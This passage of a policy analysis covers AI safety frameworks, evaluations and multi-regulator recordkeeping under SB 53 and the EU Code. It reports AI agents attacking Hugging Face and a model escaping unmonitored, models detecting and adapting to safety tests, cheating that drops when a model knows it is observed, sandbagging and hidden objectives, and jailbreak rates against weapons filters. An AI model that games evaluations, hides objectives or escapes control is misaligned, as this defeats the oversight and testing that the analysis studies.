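OpenAI's changes went in the other direction in at least one respect. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI made the expensive monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models.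 In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Neither rewrite shows that SB 53 made a company promise less. Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing failure. Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments weakening without clear justification in 2025, before the law took effect, so competition and changing technology can weaken commitments without any fines. SB 53 may even slow the weakening, because a company that materially changes its framework now has to publish the new version with a justification. Before the law, it could quietly replace the file.

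### A separate document for the regulator

Anthropic also keeps its legal document separate from its policy. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement, and much of that framework grew out of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as the company's capability tiers, protection of model weights and incident response.

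The split lets lawyers write the binding text narrowly and carefully while safety researchers revise the other document as they learn. Anthropic has needed that freedom to revise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

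But if the compliance document is the only "framework" in the legal sense, the state probably cannot fine Anthropic under SB 53 for breaking its scaling policy. Enforcement of that more ambitious policy would then depend on reputation and general consumer law. The two documents can also contradict each other, and a plaintiff would quote whichever was worse for the company. A developer that keeps both should mark which one is binding and check every revision against the other document.

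### How the published frameworks score

In a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

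Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The study also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company had perfect audits and no risk officer, and another had the reverse, each would score 50 percent on those two criteria and the ceiling would be 100 percent.

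| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting commitments that competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can improve without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

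Other weaknesses are harder to fix by copying another company's framework. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on plans to look for unknown risks. On loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had.

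The scores measure documents, and a company with a thin document may be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgment. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. The most useful finding for a developer is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but that it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

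Ratings and fines pull against each other here. A precise commitment raises a company's score and also makes a breach easier to prove.

### One commitment in three wordings

Companies can manage most of that conflict by choosing what to be precise about. These three invented clauses all deal with monitoring, which failed before the Hugging Face attack.

- **Vague:** "We apply appropriate monitoring to our most capable models and may consider further measures."
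- **Brittle:** "The Frontier Risk team will read the logs of every test of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations within 15 days."
- **Durable:** "Automated monitoring will run during all training and testing of every model, unless tests from the past six months show that the model cannot break into a protected system. It will alert a person on duty within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The executive responsible for safety must approve any exception in writing."

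| What changes | Vague | Brittle | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | No effect | The clause misses models that the law now covers | No effect |
| A smaller model becomes good at hacking | The company decides what is "appropriate" | The clause doesn't cover the model | Monitoring runs until tests clear the model |
| The company reorganises its safety staff | No effect | Nobody holds the duty | The duty stays with whoever is the responsible executive |
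| The number of tests grows a hundredfold | No effect | Staff can't read the logs in time, and the company breaks its promise daily | Software does the extra work, at a cost |
| Someone alleges a breach | Almost impossible to prove | Easy to prove, even when harmless | Easy to prove, and the breach matters |

The vague clause survives every change because it commits the company to almost nothing. OpenAI could have satisfied it in July even though monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A clause that applied only to models the company considered dangerous would have failed for the same reason. The durable clause therefore covers models by default and requires the company to produce evidence before it switches monitoring off.

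The brittle clause is precise about the wrong things, namely a number copied from a statute, a method taken from present working habits, and the name of a team. Teams do not always last. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. If OpenAI had promised that this team would carry out a particular check, the dispute over whether the team still existed could have become a dispute over whether OpenAI had broken the law.

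The durable clause's drawbacks are that the company must pay to monitor many harmless models and that the 30-minute limit gives a prosecutor a clear standard. The company would also have to define "a protected system" and consider that a model might hide its abilities during the test. It can put those details in a technical annex and revise the annex as the tests improve, as long as it publishes material changes and the reasons for them.

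Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026 and due by 1 January 2027, to develop an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block chemical and biological weapons requests. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic said it was moderately confident of success and promised a report comparing the method with the programme. It marked the goal complete on 6 October.

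The goal let engineers choose their technique and gave readers a date and a comparison for judging the result. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and a roadmap goal is easier to drop than a binding commitment, so the example is more useful for wording goals than for enforcing them.

### The four tests and the five futures

Demand for safety frameworks is currently strong. Three state laws and the Code of Practice call for them, although the three states worked from one template, and in China they are voluntary. A core framework with a short annex for each regime would serve readers in all of these places better than several separate documents.

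The evidence that frameworks reduce risk without a law is mixed. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of a threshold in its own framework, so a framework can restrain a company even when pausing is expensive. But OpenAI also had a framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The benefit depends on whether the framework contains rules staff have to follow during ordinary work.

A framework is easy to revise, as Anthropic's quick succession of versions shows, but keeping its promises can be very demanding, and publicly dropping one invites criticism. Legal exposure is higher than for most practices because officials judge the company against its own words.

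| Future | Demand for a framework | What happens to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Continues in the EU and three states, and may spread | Clauses tied to one state's numbers need repeated editing |
| US federal minimum | Federal duty, with stricter state rules on top | States may demand more detail, so vague clauses are at risk |
| US federal-only rule | One federal duty replaces the state versions | State annexes go, and the core remains |
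| Government approval of releases | Officials would probably ask for one with each application | Vague clauses would give officials little to assess, and precise ones could become conditions of approval |
| Deregulation | Ends in the US, continues for signatories of the EU's Code | Promises still matter under general consumer law |

If only federal rules applied, companies could face larger penalties for breaking framework commitments, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act sets penalties per day. If a court treated a broken commitment as a breach of the bill's transparency rules, a 30-day monitoring lapse could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The level of detail in frameworks may also change without a new statute, since Singer and colleagues list it among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

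Under deregulation, a company could delete its framework without breaking any American frontier law. General laws would still hold it responsible for what it told customers while the framework was in place. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests on such laws, which the July bill would leave to the states.

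## Risk assessments and model evaluations

A threshold in a safety framework restrains a company only if somebody measures the company's models against it. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A risk assessment is a longer process that includes these tests, in which a company works out how a model could contribute to serious harm, measures whether it can, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

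Suppose a company plans to release a model in spring 2027. One threat it lists is that a small group with some university training in biology, but no experience of weapons work, uses the model to make a known pathogen and release it. Assessing that threat takes six steps, and the rules differ greatly in how much they specify about each. The EU column below follows Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text. The state column follows the statutes in AGORA, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315.

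| Step | EU Code of Practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Four named risks and any others the company finds, with scenarios for each | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it |
| Work out what the model would contribute | Model the pathways to harm with state-of-the-art methods | Nothing specific |
| Choose tests | Valid, reproducible and state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones | The company describes its own approach |
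| Elicit the model's full ability | Match the skills of likely attackers and guard against deliberate underperformance | Nothing specific |
| Compare the result with a threshold | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Thresholds of the company's choice |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and justify the decision to the AI Office | Describe how the company reviews assessments before release or extensive internal use, and publish a summary of the results |

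### From a threat to a test

The Code tells companies to gather information that doesn't depend on the model, from sources such as expert interviews, incident databases and forecasts. In this example, interviews with laboratory scientists might identify four steps the group would have to complete: planning, obtaining materials, making the pathogen in the laboratory and releasing it. Suppose the group's chances of completing these steps are 50, 40, 10 and 50 percent. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent.

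With these invented figures, a model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance from 1 to 2 percent, while a model that raised the laboratory step from 10 to 40 percent would raise the overall chance to 4 percent. This is why the company should test help with failed laboratory work before it tests knowledge of textbook facts. The state laws also support this order, since they exclude harm from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere.

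Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model. This comes closest to measuring the threat, but it takes weeks and usually has few participants. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers all three kinds of test, including one uplift trial on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic scenario. It has separate automated tests for two thresholds, CB-1 (help with known chemical and biological weapons) and CB-2 (help with novel ones).

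### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators often use a "helpful-only" version, with little or no training to refuse. They also give the model tools, more computing time and better prompts. Under the Code, evaluators must at least match the elicitation effort that attackers in the scenario could manage, and the model's tools must match those that customers will have.

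A model's chance of solving a problem also rises with repeated attempts. If it succeeds on 20 percent of tries, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a good answer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' methods with the Code, notes that Anthropic reported five-try results in its weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

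The Code also sets out what the people running the tests need:

- **Access** to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning and internal activity. The company must protect the model from theft while it gives this access.
- **Information**, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past results.
- **Time**, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.
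- **Staff and computing power**, including engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

Twenty business days is a long time to test a model at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks later, so a test of that length would take up more than half the working days between the two releases. The Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A company's new flagship will rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher.

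### Comparing the result with a threshold

A company following the Code defines tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. When it compares results with the tiers, it must leave a margin for abilities the tests missed, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users get around.

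These comparisons involve a good deal of judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

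Comparing a model with its predecessor saves time but repeats any mistake in the earlier judgment. Anthropic decided that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Its judgment about Mythos 5 was unclear, and if that judgment was wrong, the one about Opus 5 may be wrong too.

### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once a model reaches a threshold, the decision depends on its safeguards. The Code requires companies to test these against people trying to defeat them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often one attack gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

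Both rates look low, but an attacker can keep trying. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 51 percent against Astra and 95 percent against Neon. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, and one successful answer is far from enough to build a working weapon. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a low failure rate alone. It also has to notice and block accounts that keep trying.

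The Code then requires the company to explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In this example, one condition might be a new tool that lets the model control laboratory equipment. Staff can use the list of conditions to decide when to repeat the assessment. Even if none of these conditions occurs, the Code requires a new assessment about every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

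### Models that only the company uses

A company may use a model for months before customers can. The model may write the company's code and work on its servers, so the main danger is that it evades control or weakens the systems meant to catch it. The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market, but only lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses.

The state laws partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of internal risk every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while New York and Illinois have to agree to the change. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a portal for sending the summaries confidentially. The statutes don't specify what the assessment must contain, so the strength of the duty depends on the company's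 own framework.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of a fuller assessment. In it, the company assesses reversible and irreversible harms from internal use separately, and judges catastrophe from customers' use unlikely by comparison. It also describes its controls, such as software that reviews records of the models' work, isolated test environments and code reviews. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 also has a section on internal deployment.

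### Tests that wear out

If a model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, evaluators can't tell whether the successor is slightly or much more capable, so they have to write harder tests. Anthropic added two new benchmarks to its cyber evaluations for Opus 5 alone. Published questions can also end up in training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes how Anthropic has shifted since February 2026 from treating tests as simply passed or failed towards judging overall risk.

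The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Constantin (2026) reports the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. OpenAI has also seen it in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

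Anthropic examined models' internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found evidence linking the model's awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

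A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

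An evaluator could correct for awareness if its effect were known. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *x* its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises one and *y* its rate when it does not. The test then shows:

observed rate = a·x + (1 − a)·y

If a model recognises 43 percent of test situations, and the rate is 7 percent in those and 34 percent in the rest, the observed rate is 0.43 × 7 + 0.57 × 34, or about 22 percent. These figures are illustrative and come from different set-ups. To recover the 34, the evaluator needs both the share of situations recognised (*a*) and the rate in those situations (*x*), and companies seldom publish *x*. An easy way to estimate *x* is to tell the model that it is in a test, as peralice did.

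Some parts of an assessment age much more slowly than its scores.

| Part | What makes it out of date | What a company can still do with it two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one test | A stronger model, or leaked questions | Show what it knew when it released the model |
| Threshold | Better evidence about which abilities matter | Explain past decisions |
| Elicitation methods and software | New tools and longer tasks | Run new tests with modest changes |
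| Full transcripts of tests | Very little | Grade them again, for example to look for signs of test awareness |
| Threat model | Changes in what attackers can do without AI | Choose new tests for the same hurdles |

Transcripts are easy to keep and useful to regulators. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

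### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that even better behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective perfectly leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes their tests, and a model with one passes half the time. After a pass, the chance is:

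(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3 percent

If there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and such a model would recognise tests well enough to pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9.5 percent. More tests of the same kind would help little, because the model could use the same skill to pass them all.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They cite work in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They would check the probes by switching off parts of the model and by comparing it before and after safety training. They propose a voluntary pilot and concede that outsiders can't yet run all three methods securely on the largest models. They also take seriously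 the objection that a probe may track something other than deception, which would replace one kind of false confidence with another.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is right about claims of absence, but it doesn't show that companies are breaking the law. SB 53 requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk under its own framework, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu also distinguish between complying with a statute and verifying the claim behind it. A developer can act on their argument now by writing only what its tests support. "We found no concealment in 2,000 audited conversations, and the model appeared to recognise 43 percent of them as tests" will hold up better under scrutiny than "the model is not deceptive".

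### Safety cases and risk reports

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out the most important part, which is considering safety throughout design. Engineers judge an aircraft safe based on their design decisions as well as its test flights. Most safety cases for AI start after training and rest on evidence that the finished model shows no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues want them to begin with the first design choices and continue until the company retires the model.

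Evidence about how a company trained a model, such as whether it filtered out dangerous data, would still be useful when the model recognises that it is being tested, because that evidence doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally under observation.

The main objection to safety cases is that a company asked to argue for safety will look for reasons to believe in it. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for bad "epistemic effects" and would rather see developers collect evidence. A plain risk report serves that purpose better, because its writer can state the evidence, estimate the danger and conclude that it is high. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks from the start, and that safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp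 a decision.

Anthropic's August document combines the two. It is titled a risk report, but it argues claim by claim and has a section on limitations. It concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model's goals conflict with its developers' intentions in most situations, is "very unlikely". It bases this on four weaker claims, each rating the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail independently. But if a model recognises tests, that could undermine several of them at once, and the report lists undetected test awareness among its limitations.

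Developers can also use such documents to report unfavorable findings. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The structure of a safety case makes each weak step in the argument visible, but it is useful to a developer only if the writers are free to conclude that the model is not safe enough.

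### The four tests and the five futures

Regulatory demand for risk assessments and model evaluations is strong. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations, the Code specifies how to run them, and the state laws require large developers to assess risks under their frameworks. China's tests mostly cover content. Even when no law requires them, evaluations reduce risk if managers act on the results, as OpenAI did when tests led it to pause work on Astra.

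Adapting model evaluations to new rules costs less than it seems, because companies have to replace tests that are no longer useful anyway. The larger demands are skilled staff, computing power and time before release. The main legal risk is overstatement, since the state laws forbid materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. They exempt statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and dated transcripts help to prove both.

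| Future | Demand for assessments | What happens to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Continues, with the EU's standards the most detailed | Tests that meet the Code also supply the state summaries |
| US federal minimum | A national duty, to which states can add | Threat models and methods carry over; some states may ask for particular tests |
| US federal-only rule | A national duty alone | The three states' internal-use summaries would probably end, but the monitoring behind them stays useful |
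| Government approval | Every release depends on one | Officials would want transcripts and proof of thorough elicitation |
| Deregulation | Ends in the US and continues in the EU | The company still needs the results to choose its safeguards |

If AI developers need government approval, officials who must treat them equally may fix a list of tests and pass marks. Developers would then have a strong incentive to train for those tests, which would become less informative faster while the law still required them. A developer that kept its own threat models and harder private tests could at least tell when passing the official tests no longer meant much.

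## Keeping one set of records for several regulators

A developer that releases a model in both Paris and San Francisco has to describe the same test results to several authorities, in documents with different readers, deadlines and confidentiality rules. If separate teams write these from their own notes, the documents will soon be inconsistent.

### Five documents about one model

The state laws require the shortest document. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report giving a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety framework. A company can put all of this in its usual system card.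 New York requires the same report, though Gluck notes that its law omits California's encouragement to match or exceed industry best practice.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a much longer document, the safety and security model report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the report to include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk, how the company ran and scored each test, and why it judges the risk acceptable. The report must also include the system prompt, describe how the company uses the model to develop or test other models, and outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months.

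The EU's technical documentation describes the model as a product, including its architecture, size, training compute, energy use, data sources and licences. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to have this documentation ready at release and to give business customers the parts they need to build on the model. Signatories must normally answer those customers' further questions within 14 days. A separate public summary describes the training data by type of source, such as web crawling, purchased datasets or user data. A California law older than SB 53 also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

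The fifth document does not exist yet. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise "model cards" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, but the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives calls the document a transparency report. The report's contents would nearly match California's, but the company would have to supply the summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer could need a new report after releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, if the change is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

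| Document | Who reads it | When it is due | What the company may leave out | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency report | The public | By release of a new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | Redacted material for 5 years |
| Code's model report | AI Office; the public gets a summary only where needed to manage risk | By EU release; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith and gets an interim report | Only what national security law requires | Detailed descriptions of the model, tests and safeguards for 10 years after release |
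| EU technical documentation | Business customers; the AI Office and national authorities on request | By EU release, with later updates | Precise figures, for some readers | All versions until 10 years after release |
| EU training-data summary | The public | By EU release | Detail that would reveal trade secrets | The Code sets no separate period |
| FRONTIER Act model card (proposed) | The public; the Commerce Department gets an unredacted copy | By release, or later for confidential deployments on security grounds | As in California, plus the company's risk-prevention mechanisms | Redacted material for 5 years after publication |

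The EU and Illinois retention periods can end on different dates. A company that releases a model everywhere on 1 March 2027 and withdraws it on 1 June 2029 must keep the EU documentation until at least 1 March 2037. METR reports that Illinois requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, here until 1 June 2034. The company can safely delete the whole file on the later of two dates, ten years after release or five years after withdrawal. The withdrawal date matters only if the model stays in use for more than five years.

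Several bills have required developers to keep records for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. California's vetoed SB 1047 included this rule, and the federal FRONTIER Act repeats it with looser wording. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to keep each audit report while "a frontier model of such developer" is deployed, plus five years. Read literally, this means a company that always has some frontier model deployed could never delete an audit report.

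### Writing each fact once

A company can avoid most of the duplication by keeping one dated internal record and drawing every document from it. Each entry contains a claim about the model, the evidence for it, the decision the company took, and the people responsible for the claim and the decision. Labels show which version of the model the entry concerns, how sensitive each part is, when staff may delete the entry, and which documents have used it.

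Staff never overwrite an entry. They correct a mistake by adding a new entry linked to the old one, so the record shows what the company believed on any given day. This practice also supplies the version numbers and change log that the Code requires when a company updates its model report, and it protects the documentation from unintended alterations, as the Code also requires.

The EU already uses a small version of this design. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is a single form in which each field lists who is entitled to see it, and some readers get a less precise figure. If a company records its training compute as 2.37 × 10^26 operations, the AI Office would receive 2.4 × 10^26, a national authority would receive only the order of magnitude, 10^26, and business customers would not receive the figure.

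METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. It shows that one text can cover much of both regimes, although no regulator has approved it.

A single set of records can span several databases. The Code allows signatories to keep evidence of their risk decisions in several places and compile it when the AI Office asks. Each fact should have one authoritative entry, with links to transcripts or contracts stored elsewhere.

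Suppose 50 facts are each copied into four documents, and each copy has a 2 percent chance of being mistyped or out of date. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 copies is wrong is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98 percent. Generating the documents from one record nearly eliminates disagreements between them. But an error in that record then appears in every document that uses it, so a list of the documents that used each entry is essential for correcting it.

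### One test result in every document

Suppose evaluators test an unreleased model on 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, a possible bottleneck for someone trying to make a pathogen. The company has decided that a model scoring 50 percent would be dangerous without extra safeguards, and it acts at 40 percent to leave a margin. The entry reads:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
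| Claim | Without safeguards, the model answers 84 of 200 questions correctly, or 42 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 49) |
| Evidence | Test on 12 January 2027; one attempt per question, with web search; professional biologists scored 38 percent; transcripts in a restricted store |
| Decision | Release only with a filter, which blocked 198 of the 200 questions in a second test |
| Responsible people | The head of biological evaluations for the claim; the executive responsible for safety for the decision, on 20 January |

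The company then draws a different amount from this entry for each document.

| Document | What it takes from the entry |
|---|---|
| State transparency report | A summary: the model passed the company's action level for laboratory help, the company added a filter, and no outside evaluator took part |
| Code's model report | Both test results, the method, the biologists' score, the safety margin, the reasons for release, and at least five random samples of questions and answers from each test |
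| EU technical documentation | No score in the standard form, but a detailed account of the test ready for the AI Office on request; business customers see only the resulting restrictions on use |
| EU training-data summary | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act model card | The state summary in machine-readable form |

The public summary requires the most care. If the company redacts the score, California requires it to describe and justify the redaction. A summary that never mentions the score may avoid that duty, but it could mislead readers if it is reassuring. For example, the company would struggle to defend saying "The model showed no unusual ability in laboratory work" when the AI Office's copy shows that the model outscored professional biologists.

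### When a regulator adds a field or shortens a deadline

Lawmakers often change a bill's reporting requirements before passing it. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require that transparency reports include capability thresholds, the scores at which a model counts as dangerous. The enacted law requires a description of these thresholds in the framework but not in the transparency report. A company using the record above could have added the 50 percent threshold to its report template and later removed it without asking the evaluators for anything.

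The record is less useful if it omits a fact that a regulator later asks for. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the final law required companies to state whether each test environment could reach outside systems, the entry above would be incomplete, because it mentions web search but not whether the test computers could reach the company's own servers. Staff would have to reconstruct that from old network settings, if those still existed. Evaluators should therefore save a test's full set-up, including details that no form yet requests.

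The intended reader of a document can also change. For example, the California Legislature made assessments of internal use confidential while amending SB 53. If a company's records carry sensitivity labels, it can send the same facts to a different reader by changing the template and rechecking the labels.

A complete record can help a company meet a shorter deadline. Suppose a company needs 12 business days to compile the Code's model report from scattered notes, or three from a complete record. With the 15-day extension, it has enough time either way. If the AI Office refused the extension, a company working from scattered notes would have to finish testing earlier or delay the release by up to 12 days. A complete record wouldn't shorten the evaluations or the legal review, which may take longer than the writing.

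### How well companies document their models now

California's legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose, supports this finding. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

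The 2025 index used new indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test. It also measures what companies publish, and a company that publishes little may still keep excellent records. The index is therefore better evidence for mandatory disclosure than for any particular way of keeping records. The case for a single record depends mostly on the earlier reasoning about errors and delays.

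### What management standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international management standard for AI, meaning that it sets rules for how an organisation runs its processes. It requires named responsibilities, risk assessments, controlled documents, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers, and outside bodies can certify a company against it. These practices keep a record accurate after the people who designed it leave. However, the standard sets no pass mark for dangerous capabilities, so a certificate shows that a company has a working process but gives little evidence about whether its model is safe.

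The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, is voluntary and offers no certificate. It sorts the work into govern, map, measure and manage. A developer can use these headings to check its records for gaps, such as a risk it has measured but assigned to nobody. The NIST framework can also help a large developer comply with SB 53, which requires it to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its own safety framework.

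European standards could matter more. METR notes that developers can show compliance with the AI Act through either the Code or a European harmonised standard, so a harmonised standard for general-purpose models could give them a second route with its own forms. Because the European standards bodies have so far concentrated on high-risk systems, a developer has little reason to design its records around their drafts.

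### Lawyers, attackers and courts

Engineers who expect a prosecutor to read their notes may write less, or ask a lawyer to soften every sentence. The record would fill with phrases such as "results were within expectations", which help neither the regulator nor the next evaluator. A company can reduce this problem by keeping legal advice in a separate file and letting lawyers edit the documents that leave the company but not the record itself. It can't eliminate the problem, because engineers know the record may reach a court.

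Dated records carry legal risk. The July text of the FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in its transparency report, and a dated entry is good evidence of what the company knew. A company that recorded 42 percent in January could hardly claim in March that it was unaware of the model's ability. But the same entry protects an honest company, because the bill, like the state laws, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company with no record of its reasons would struggle to qualify. Destroying awkward evidence is rarely an option, since the EU commitments alone require records to be kept for ten years.

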